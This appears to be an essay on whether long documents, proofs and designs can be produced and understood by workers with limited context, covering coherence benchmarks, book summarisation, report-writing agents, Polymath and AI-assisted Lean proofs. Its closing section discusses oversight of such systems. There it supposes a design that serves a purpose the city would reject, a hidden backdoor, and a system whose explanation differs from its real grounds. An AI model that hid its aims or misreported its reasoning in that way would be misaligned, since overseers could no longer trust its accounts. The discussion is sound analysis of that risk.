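Brooks had only two people write the System/360 manual because its many small decisions had to agree. Any long document poses the same problem. Suppose a city wants a 100-page report comparing its two transit designs, and ten workers each write a chapter from separate briefs. Even if every chapter were accurate and well written, the report could still be bad.

### What a long text needs that its chapters don't

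The report needs one line of argument. If one author recommends the first design in the cost chapter because it is cheaper, and another recommends the second in the reliability chapter because it has fewer delays, someone has to decide how much delay the saving is worth and arrange the chapters so that readers can follow the reasoning. The report should explain the single track once, not in all four chapters where it matters. It also has to use terms consistently. If "capacity" means seats on a train in chapter 3 and passengers per hour in chapter 7, readers who compare the two figures will draw the wrong conclusion.

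Early passages also have to prepare readers for later ones. If the final recommendation depends on the risk of flooding, chapter 2 should describe the flood plain, but that chapter's author may have no reason to mention it.

Wan and Chen (2026) point out in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* that each new passage of a novel has to fit everything the writer has already established, so the work of staying consistent grows faster than the story's length.

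### Measuring the parts and the whole

Local quality is the easier of the two to measure. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports a blind comparison in which readers judged excerpts of up to 450 words by AI models and trained writers. The paper defends using excerpts by arguing that people also write novels piece by piece. But a reader who sees only an excerpt can't tell whether it contradicts earlier chapters, for example by including a character who has already died.

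The quality of the parts and the coherence of the whole can change separately. *Deep-Reporter* (2026), which describes a system that writes illustrated reports, scores the content of the sections separately from the coherence and fluency of the full report. Replacing a simple search-and-write method with an AI agent raised one model's full-report score from 8.6 to 30.9, but its section score only from 6.4 to 12.2. Extra training then raised the section score to 41.7.

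One way to measure coherence is to mark where readers get lost. Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, paid four proofreaders to highlight every confusing passage in AI-written summaries of books and write a question about each. When a summary mentioned "a mysterious man", for example, the reader asked who he was. The researchers sorted the problems into eight types, including missing people, missing motives, sudden jumps and repetition. They had GPT-4 look for the same types of problems and scored each summary by the share of its sentences that had none. People who checked the highlighted passages agreed with 78% of GPT-4's choices and 80% of the proofreaders'.

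Another way is to count contradictions. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, had an AI judge search stories for 19 types of error and quote the conflicting passages. In one story, a patient was Michael Johnson in the hospital's records and Robert Wilson on his identity card. The number of errors rose roughly in proportion to story length, so the researchers reported errors per 10,000 words.

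That measure becomes misleading for much longer stories because judges miss more of the contradictions. For an early version of Wan and Chen's system, the measured rate fell by about 40% when the target length rose from 20,000 to 50,000 words, and by about 40% again at 100,000. They now ask the judge to check roughly the last 10,000 words against everything before them, and to report only errors that appear in those last words.

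The figures also depend heavily on the judge. *Lost in Stories* reports about 0.1 errors per 10,000 words for GPT-5. Wan and Chen, using a different judge, found more than 5 in stories of similar length by the newer GPT-5.6 Luna. The counts are therefore useful for ranking systems under the same judge, but unreliable as absolute error rates. Even a text with no contradictions may lack an argument.

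### Summarising a book from its pieces

In 2021, an OpenAI team that included Christiano tried a form of iterated amplification on whole novels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used versions of GPT-3 that could read only about 2,000 tokens at once. The method had four steps:

1. A program cuts the book into short sections.
2. The model summarises each section, and also sees as many summaries of earlier sections as will fit.
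3. The program joins several summaries together, and the model summarises the result.
4. The process repeats until one summary remains.

The team trained the model on summaries that people wrote and on people's choices between pairs of the model's summaries. These people judged each step only against the text the model had been given, so they did not have to read the book. The team estimated that collecting training examples from people who had read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

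For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on just over 15%, but it averaged far below human writers. Wu and colleagues wrote that the summaries lacked coherence and often "read more as a list of events from the book". Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any individual step, because mistakes built up from one level to the next.

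Some mistakes came from seeing too little text. When someone in *Pride and Prejudice* asks for the main character's hand, the model reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that it is an invitation to dance. A model that can read the whole chapter should avoid that mistake. Wu and colleagues also described a harder case, in which small signs of love or resentment run through a book. Each is too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the signs are lost before anyone can combine them into a theme. Ought's judges had the same trouble with the review of the film about Ruth.

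This is good evidence that a fixed tree of summaries loses connections, but weaker evidence against HCH. The model at the top could not query the lower levels about, for example, how the heroine's feelings had changed, and nobody could redivide the book after learning what it was about.

Chang and colleagues later compared this tree with a method in which the model read a book in order and updated one running summary after each piece. They expected this might work better, because each step would take account of what came before. But for GPT-4's summaries of 100 recent books, proofreaders found no problems in 89% of the sentences when the model merged separate summaries, and in 82% when it updated a running one.

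Updating is harder because the model has to decide what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganise the summary. With Claude 2, increasing the size of each piece from about 2,000 tokens to 88,000 raised the coherence score for updating from 78.6 to 90.9, while the score for merging barely changed, from 91.1 to 90.3. Larger pieces mean fewer rewrites, so the number of rewrites seems to have been the problem. Readers still preferred the updated summaries for detail, by 83% to 11%. Coherence scoring did not involve comparing a summary with the book, so a smooth summary could score well even if it left out the most important connection.

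### How well models understand whole books

Newer models can read an entire novel at once, and the best ones benefit from it. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,124 questions about 103 novels, excluding any question that at least one of four leading models could answer from memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79.6% correctly when given the whole book and 60.6% when it could only search for short passages. It could make up to eight searches, which together would return about 12,000 tokens, less than 5% of an average English novel in the collection.

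GPT-4.1 also did better with the whole book, scoring 72.1% compared with 58.1% with searches. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored about the same either way, 49.6% with the book and 50.1% with searches, so a model may need to be capable enough to benefit from the full context.

These models are from 2025, and their successors probably do better. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) measured this kind of reasoning with a test based on a detective board game. Over nine months of 2025, AI performance rose from the bottom quarter of a group of computer science students to the top 14%. Models still reasoned less well when the evidence was spread over longer texts, but the researchers expected the best ones to reach the test's ceiling by the end of 2026.

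### Paragraphs by colleagues who can't see the rest

Writing a document in pieces is harder than summarising one in pieces, because the whole document does not exist yet. The Knowledge Accelerator's workers managed to write how-to articles this way, whose tips were mostly independent. Teevan, Iqbal and von Veh (2016), in *Supporting Collaborative Writing with Microtasks*, tried it on work reports with 19 Microsoft colleagues in six groups.

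In their software, the MicroWriter, everyone first contributed ideas of a sentence or two. The group then sorted the ideas by labeling them. Each person turned a few related ideas into a paragraph without having to consider the rest of the report. The software then put the paragraphs in order, starting with those under the most popular labels.

The reports ran from 234 to 1,160 words. Half of the 14 survey respondents agreed that their report was a useful starting point, and nobody disagreed. But the paragraphs still needed reordering and smoothing, and some participants found it stressful not to see the big picture. One wrote that the hardest part was working out "how to construct a reasonable argument", and that the tool had not helped with this.

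Teevan and colleagues also used the MicroWriter to write the discussion section of their own paper. It gave them 20 paragraphs, and they merged related ones, tightened the text and made the terms consistent. They already knew the whole paper when they did this editing, which is much of what the transit report would need. The study did not compare the reports with ones written in the usual way. Four of the six groups had been working on their projects for a long time, so their members had far more context than the software gave them.

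### Parallel sections and sequential ones

LangChain, a company that makes tools for building AI agents, ran into the same difficulty. Its *Open Deep Research* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent divides a question among subagents that search the web. In early versions, agents also wrote the report's sections in parallel. This was fast, but the reports were disjointed because the agents had not coordinated. LangChain switched to a single writer that receives the research brief and all the findings and produces the whole report in one go.

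LangChain's switch to a single writer resembles the arrangement that Cognition recommends for software. LangChain still divided the research among agents, because a single agent comparing three companies tended to research each one less thoroughly. LangChain's account gives no figures comparing the two versions.

A result from Alibaba seems to point the other way. Li, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *WebWeaver*, found that reports were better when the writer worked section by section and saw only the evidence each section needed. They compared this with a writer that had all the evidence in view. AI judges scored the reports against a reference report:

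| Measure | All evidence in view | Only the section's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Insight | 42.72 | 50.02 |
| Readability | 43.82 | 49.79 |
| Accuracy of citations | 86.73% | 93.37% |

The two findings are compatible because WebWeaver limits the evidence its writer sees, but not the writer's view of the report. One agent writes all the sections in order, with the outline and its earlier sections in view. When it finishes a section, the system removes that section's source material but keeps the text. The writer can therefore see that it has already explained a term, even after the sources for that explanation are gone.

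The experiment tested whether 67,000 tokens of evidence help or hinder a writer who needs only a small part of them for each section. It did not compare sequential writing with writing everything at once, because the losing version also wrote in several steps. LangChain's single writer receives less unneeded material because its subagents clean up their findings before passing them on. Li and colleagues agree with LangChain about parallel writing, which they say often makes content and style incoherent.

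WebWeaver's section-by-section method also produced much longer reports, and an AI judge may give higher scores for length or extra detail. Judges that miss contradictions in long stories could miss them in long reports too. The gain in citation accuracy is the most convincing because it was measured by checking individual claims against their sources.

### What an outline can carry

WebWeaver's writer agent depends on an outline from a second agent, the planner, which alternates between searching for sources and revising the outline. The planner attaches references to each part of the outline, and the writer uses them to fetch the evidence. On one set of 100 research tasks, the finished outline averaged about 4,900 tokens and the report about 26,000.

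In one example, a user asked about the warning signs of Parkinson's disease, when relatives should seek help, and how to live with an implanted brain stimulator. The planner listed battery failure under emergencies and battery checks under daily care, two parts later. A writer working on emergencies can leave out routine checks because the outline shows that they come later. Two writers with separate briefs might both explain how the battery works, or each might leave it to the other.

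Revising the outline also helped. Li and colleagues took tasks for which the planner had produced three versions of the outline and had the same writer work from each. Reports written from the third version scored about two points higher on both comprehensiveness and insight than those written from the first. The later outlines also drew on more searching, so the gain did not necessarily come from better organisation.

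This is fairly strong evidence that an outline can convey much of what a writer needs to know about a whole report. However, the planner had read summaries of more than 100 web pages, so the result does not show that a project can do without an agent that has an overview. The outline was also long, at nearly a fifth of the report's length.

An outline matters most for early sections, when the writer has little finished text to look back at and only the outline shows what is coming. WebWeaver's writer has no step for revising a finished section, so if section 9 turns out to need an idea that section 2 should have introduced, the writer cannot go back and add it.

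### Novels written from a record

Wan and Chen's system, NSTAgent, takes the earlier text away too. It plans a novel, fixes the outline and writes one chapter at a time. The prompt for each chapter contains the full outline and a structured record, but none of the earlier prose. The record has three parts:

- **Characters:** where each one is, what they want, what they know and what they own.
- **Past events:** anything that has happened, is missing from the outline and may matter later.
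- **Promises to the reader:** clues, open questions and expected confrontations that a later chapter has to resolve.

After each chapter, the model updates the record and deletes the promises it has kept. It can also search or reread earlier chapters and correct factual mistakes in them. The process is therefore a relay with a good shared record, and the list of promises helps early passages prepare for later ones.

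Wan and Chen compared it with a model that rewrote a summary after every chapter and, for short stories, with one that wrote the whole story in a single response. These are the contradictions per 10,000 words:

| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 10,000 words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 100,000 words | GPT-5.6 Luna, 10,000 words | GPT-5.6 Luna, 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole story in one response | 9.3 | Not tested | 8.0 | Not tested |
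| Chapters with a rewritten summary | 9.2 | 11.8 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Chapters with a structured record | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, the summary worked as well as the structured record for short stories but did worse as the stories got longer. Each rewrite of a summary can drop a detail that seemed minor or change a fact without notice, much as repeated updating did with books. An entry in the record stays the same until the model specifically edits it.

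The model that wrote each story in one response could see the whole story so far, yet it contradicted itself more often than the chapter writers did with their record. This counts against the standing objection. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the chapter writers also had a separate plan and tools for correcting mistakes, and each of their stories cost about $0.17 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with $0.02 for a single response.

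The writers also needed to reread the text. In 20,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate of contradictions rose from 8.4 to 9.4 without the record, and to 9.8 without the tools for rereading and correcting earlier chapters. Stories written without the record had more loose ends and errors of chronology, while those written without the tools had more mistakes in details whose exact wording mattered. Both rates were still lower than the 10.9 for stories written with the rewritten summary.

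NSTAgent's outline never changes once writing begins, and the model may alter earlier chapters only to fix factual or continuity errors. A novelist who thinks of a better ending in chapter 30 can go back and plant a clue in chapter 3, but NSTAgent has no procedure for that. Its writers carry out a plan consistently, which is a narrower skill than noticing that the plan should change.

AI judges produced all of these scores. Human judgments of whole AI-written books are scarcer and less informative. For *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), people rated ten books, each by a different model, by answering questions about five random passages and then about the whole book. Coherence scored above 4 out of 5, but the researchers noted that books averaging 49,000 words can be hard for raters to follow. *MultiGhostBench* (2026) used a similar method in several languages, with two raters per book. Passages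 scored 4.45 for coherence and 3.73 for engagement. Neither study compared ways of dividing the writing. Raters who see five passages can also easily miss a clue that the author never followed up.

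## Whether understanding can be spread across workers and records

NSTAgent keeps a novel fairly consistent although the model never processes the whole text at once. Defenders of divided work can generalise from such cases and argue that understanding of the whole may belong to the workers and their shared records together, just as a person's understanding of French belongs to the brain and not to any of its cells. If so, the premise that one mind must hold the interacting parts together is false, and it no longer matters whether that mind's understanding would fit in a brief. Each worker needs its own piece, a way to find other pieces, and a procedure for bringing the right ones together when a question depends on several.

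### The room and the person inside it

Yudkowsky's "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" takes its name from John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagined himself in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and an English rule book, giving replies as good as a native speaker's. He argued that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, because he would have everything that a computer running the program has and would still not understand Chinese.

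The systems reply is that the man in the room is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the boxes of characters together understand Chinese. In response, Searle imagined the man leaving the room, having memorised the rule book, and doing all the matching in his head. The man would then contain the entire system but still not know what any character means. Searle concluded that the system doesn't know either, because everything in it is in the man.

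The philosopher Jack Copeland objects that this last step assumes that no part of a person can do something the person can't. That assumption looks false, because part of the visual system works out distances from the slight difference between the images in the two eyes, a calculation most people could not do if asked. A man who had memorised the rule book might likewise contain something that understands Chinese, even though he does not understand it himself.

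This dispute matters less than it seems to for whether a divided group can do research. Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect, and a group that answered every new question as well as an expert would be just as useful even if philosophers refused to call that understanding. He also assumes a rule book, whose author must have known a great deal about Chinese. The Turing-machine relay also needed a program from somewhere. The thought experiment is more troubling for oversight, because the man in the room could hand out a threat without knowing it.

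### Groups that know more than their members

The philosopher Kenneth Boyd distinguishes two accounts of group understanding. On a deflationary account, a group understands something only if most or all of its members do. On an inflationary account, a group's understanding can go beyond that of its members. Factored cognition needs something like the inflationary account, because its workers lack the overview by design.

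Alexander Bird has defended a similar idea about knowledge. Suppose a scientist publishes a discovery in a little-read journal and dies, and the referees forget about it. Years later, someone who needs the result searches for it and finds it. Bird holds that science knew the result all along, even while no living person did, because people who needed it could find it. Jennifer Lackey rejects this sort of view. She argues that knowledge has to be able to guide action, and nobody could act on the forgotten result until somebody read it.

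Lackey's objection seems stronger for understanding than for knowledge. A paper can store a result for decades, but if Hills is right that understanding is an ability, the paper doesn't understand the result. At most it is part of a system that does, and only while that system includes workers who know when to consult the paper and how to use what they find.

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins watched the navigation team on a US Navy ship acquire an ability of this kind, which he describes in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Some sailors took bearings on landmarks, another wrote the bearings down, and another drew them as lines on a chart. The ship's position was where the lines crossed. When the ship lost power and its gyrocompass failed, the team had to add up four numbers for every bearing, and it had no practised way of sharing the work. The sailors struggled through dozens of bearings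 before they settled into a stable division of the arithmetic. Hutchins argued that the team had found this arrangement before any of its members understood it.

So a group can reorganise itself without a designer. This is a modest example, though, because the arithmetic was easy, the sailors could talk to each other, and they all knew why the ship needed its position.

A new question that cuts across several parts of the problem tests understanding in a group as well as in one person. The test is more informative if the group repeats it after losing a member. If the answers get much worse when one particular person leaves, that person was the full-context reasoner and the others were assistants. If they get slightly worse whoever leaves, the understanding was spread across the group. Something close to this experiment happens in mathematics, where the records are unusually complete and experts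 retire and die.

### Polymath

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a problem by posting small thoughts as they occurred, so that no one person had to think very hard. He chose a problem about a generalised game of noughts and crosses. On a board with enough dimensions, any selection of a fixed share of the squares, however small the share, must contain a winning line. Mathematicians had already proved this with advanced methods, but Gowers wanted an elementary proof. The group found one after 27 people had posted about 800 substantive comments over 37 days, according to a count Gowers later published with the physicist Michael Nielsen.

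Anyone in this project could read all 170,000 words of the discussion, so nobody was a bounded worker. Justin Cranshaw and Niki Kittur, who later worked on the Knowledge Accelerator, studied the comments in 2011. They found that a small share of the participants wrote most of the content, but that almost everyone contributed something influential, and that leadership was important to the project's success. Gowers and Terence Tao, both Fields medallists, did much of the leading. The proof came out of a conversation, but a few people followed nearly all of it.

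A later Polymath project divided its problem more cleanly. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. In his proof, an estimate of how evenly the primes are spread determines a number k. For any suitable pattern of k whole numbers, infinitely many shifted copies contain at least two primes. The width of the narrowest such pattern is therefore a bound on the gap. Tao organised a project to improve every stage of the proof. The volunteers who searched for narrow patterns by computer, including Andrew Sutherland of MIT, needed to know little more than k. The group reduced k from 3.5 million to 632 and the bound on the gap to 4,680.

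Then James Maynard, working alone, changed the way the proof sieves for primes. This made the group's hardest estimates unnecessary and reduced the gap to 600. Tao found a similar method independently, and the group adopted it and reached 246. Assigning someone to find a better estimate or a narrower pattern would not have produced Maynard's idea, because the idea changed which stages the proof needed. Dividing the work was extremely effective while the plan stayed the same, but the better plan came from individuals who knew the whole argument.

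### A proof that is outliving its experts

The classification of finite simple groups shows what happens when the people who understand a whole proof start to leave. A finite group is a finite collection of symmetries, and all finite groups are built from the simple ones. The theorem lists the simple groups as several infinite families and 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians proved it over more than 10,000 journal pages, most of them written between the 1950s and the 1980s. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-step plan for finishing the proof, and he then kept track of its parts.

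Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but the part on quasithin groups existed only as a long manuscript that its author had never finished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with about 1,200 pages. For two decades, mathematicians had used a theorem with an incomplete proof. This is evidence against both sides, because neither the hundred authors, with all their papers, nor Gorenstein, who had the best view of the whole, reliably knew what had been proved.

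Most people who use the theorem have read very little of the proof, and this has caused them no trouble. Teaching the proof to a new generation is harder. Gorenstein died in 1992. His collaborators Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, later with others, have been publishing a simplified proof in a series of books since 1994, and they and other experts have worried that too few younger mathematicians will understand it when they are gone. Their worry suggests that the 10,000 pages don't contain that understanding, which is the same problem Naur described with his compiler. An AI model may get more from those pages than a graduate student does because it can read all of them, so the loss might be less permanent than it looked when people were the only readers.

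### One lemma at a time

Formal proof lets a worker take more on trust. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. In 2023 Tao, Gowers and two colleagues proved a conjecture about sets that are nearly closed under addition, and Tao organised volunteers who put the proof into Lean in about three weeks. A document called a blueprint broke the proof into small lemmas, with a graph of which depended on which. A volunteer could prove one lemma from others that nobody had yet proved in Lean, without knowing what the main theorem was for.

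A lemma in Lean is close to an ideal brief because it states exactly what the worker has to deliver, and the kernel rejects anything else. The players in Ought's relay had to wonder whether a stranger's code was correct, which is unnecessary with an accepted lemma. However, the people who drew up the blueprint had to understand the proof, and the kernel does not check whether a lemma is worth proving.

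AI models now divide proofs this way on a much larger scale. In August 2026 Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic reports that it worked largely autonomously for 11 days. The work was divided into "cards", each consisting of one theorem statement in a shared dependency graph and, once accepted, its proof. Anthropic counts 29,511 theorems in the result. Claude presumably chose many of these statements itself, which is more than the volunteers of 2023 had to do. But Andrew Wiles had published his proof in 1995, so the main line of the argument already existed.

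### Seventeen million lines

The most striking case in new mathematics is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, whose zeros determine how the primes are distributed, lie on a single line. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved this and a more general version with Claude in November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that every file compiles, that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written kernel also accepted the proof. Sutherland ran his own checks and reached the same verdict.

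Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on this problem and had tried to learn every tool that might help. By his account, he set the direction, combining two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and steered the work to the right counterpart of that setting. He says Claude then came up with one astonishing step after another. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", he wrote in the announcement, which Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes.

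Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, describes the idea that Alpöge credits to Claude. The proof builds on a method Sergei Stepanov used on an analogous problem with polynomials. If a polynomial of degree D vanishes m times at each of N points, then N × m ≤ D, so a large m forces N to be small. Vanishing many times has no obvious meaning for whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating it with a chain of theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain would have about √X links.

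At the start, then, the project had something close to a full-context reasoner. Quanta Magazine notes that the result seems to have required Alpöge's expertise, unlike other recent AI proofs. Most of the 377 results OpenAI released that October came from a single prompt, according to the coverage Torres (2026) collects in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. It is less clear who had the overview by the end. Maier reports that Alpöge has not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and that nobody could explain it from start to finish in the days after the announcement.

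The proof's length does not show that workers with short briefs wrote it. Its 17 million lines are almost certainly more than a model can read at once, so the files must have carried much of the argument from one session to the next, but each session may still have had a great deal of context. A smaller result from a few months earlier, which raised the share of the zeros known to lie on Riemann's line to at least 67.2%, gives a clearer idea of how Claude divides such work. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and handed the vetting to 60 copies of itself. That arrangement, a lead agent with many checkers, is very different from a tree of isolated workers. Anthropic says that two of its mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then examined the work to understand it.

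This shows that a discovery can be correct even when it goes far beyond what the person guiding it can follow. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky's challenge about workers who start from arithmetic and have one day each, because Claude started with knowledge of most published number theory.

### Correct and understood

Within days of the Riemann proof, on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Some of the reduction is only tighter code, since their more readable edition has about 300,000 lines. But shortening the proof was also something like a test of understanding. Grimm's mark of understanding was the ability to tell which changes make no difference, and nobody could cut a proof that far without some of that ability. Together, a few people, a model and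 a checked record evidently had it, however it was distributed among them.

Outside readers made slower progress. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the argument in 14 components and compresses it into three moves. First, an estimate limits certain sums over primes, in one direction, throughout ranges from Y to Y^(3/2). Second, any zero to the right of Riemann's line would push the sums past that limit somewhere, so no such zeros exist. Third, the symmetry of the zeta function rules out zeros on the left. Nearly all the difficulty is in the estimate. The second and third moves are routine for specialists, and Lean has confirmed them separately with the estimate taken as given.

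Rubinstein, with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, has also drafted a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 numbered hypotheses and proves none of them outright. A reader of the map and the guide could explain how the rest of the proof uses the estimate, but would struggle to say why the estimate holds or whether it would still hold for a different family of functions. An outline that clearly marks which steps it leaves unexplained is enough to organise work on a proof, but not to answer questions about those steps.

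Experts worked through the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis quickly. This weaker statement keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the strip where they could lie, without putting them on the line in the middle. OpenAI released its proof on 6 October 2026, and by 19 October Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) had reported that experts had unpacked it. One of them, Alexander Dunn, called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It relied in part on techniques that he and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered, so they already had most of what they needed to follow it. The full Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, and hardly anyone can know all of that.

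So the difference between the two proofs shows that correctness and understanding can come at very different times, not that one proof came from a more divided process. In early September, Tao (2026) had warned that AI solutions to key open problems could hold back a field. A mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, might settle the question in a way that spoils it as a source of further advances.

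Persiflage (2026), a number theorist, is more hopeful in the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, putting understanding ahead of being first and looking forward to learning from the proof as mathematicians come to understand it together. The experience with the quasi-Riemann hypothesis supports this hope. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thought the full proof was too long and rough to say yet whether it would yield new ideas. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three AI-assisted results by how far people have "digested" them and puts the Riemann proof last, but notes that it at least has a human author to help with the digesting.

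David Holmes, one of the mathematicians behind the Leiden Declaration on AI in mathematics, told Quanta Magazine that the traditional author can answer further questions about the work. An author who can do this has shown that they understand the work. Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, requires contributors to disclose how much of their paper they understand.

### Who can judge the system's aims

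People could accept the Riemann proof without understanding it because they only had to read the definitions behind five theorem statements, and the kernels checked the rest. Claude's reasons for suggesting √X links don't affect whether the proof is valid. A transit system can't be fully checked this way, because nobody can write down everything a city wants from its trains. A design could meet every written requirement and still serve a purpose the city would reject, such as making the city dependent on one supplier.

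If the system alone understands the design, the most direct way to find such a purpose is to ask the system. Christiano's notion of universality was meant to make this work, because a group with that property would know about a hidden backdoor even if none of its members did. Its defenders can add that people already oversee things that none of them fully understands. No minister, auditor or judge fully understands a modern state, but together they catch a good deal of wrongdoing. The workers in a divided system could question one another in the same way, and people could read any part of the record.

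Critics reply that the system's account of itself is just another of its outputs. The Navier–Stokes problem shows the risk of relying on such an account. OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 with a written proof and a Lean proof, and Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that the two do not correspond. Anyone who read the written proof to learn what Lean's kernel had verified was studying a different argument. An explanation of a transit design could likewise differ from the real grounds for the design, and there is no kernel to verify the design itself.

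The comparison with government also leaves out that auditors know what theft is and can recognise it in the accounts, even if they don't understand the whole state. Searle, in his room, couldn't recognise fraud, because he understands neither the characters for an honest answer nor those for a fraudulent one. Most bounded workers are somewhere in between. The worker who compares construction costs understands costs and would notice a bribe in the budget, but would not notice that twelve reasonable choices in other branches all favour the same supplier. To catch that, some worker must have the job of looking for patterns across the branches and must know what a suspicious one looks like.

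People could also wait to use a design until they can explain it. For the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the delay would have been about two weeks. For the Riemann hypothesis, even with the whole field reading and AI models helping, the 13 hypotheses in Rubinstein's guide were still unproved there after the shorter Lean proof had passed every check. Mathematicians lose nothing by waiting, since a proof does no harm while they study it. A company with a rival that does not wait would have to give up the lead, which is why Christiano wanted safe methods to keep pace.
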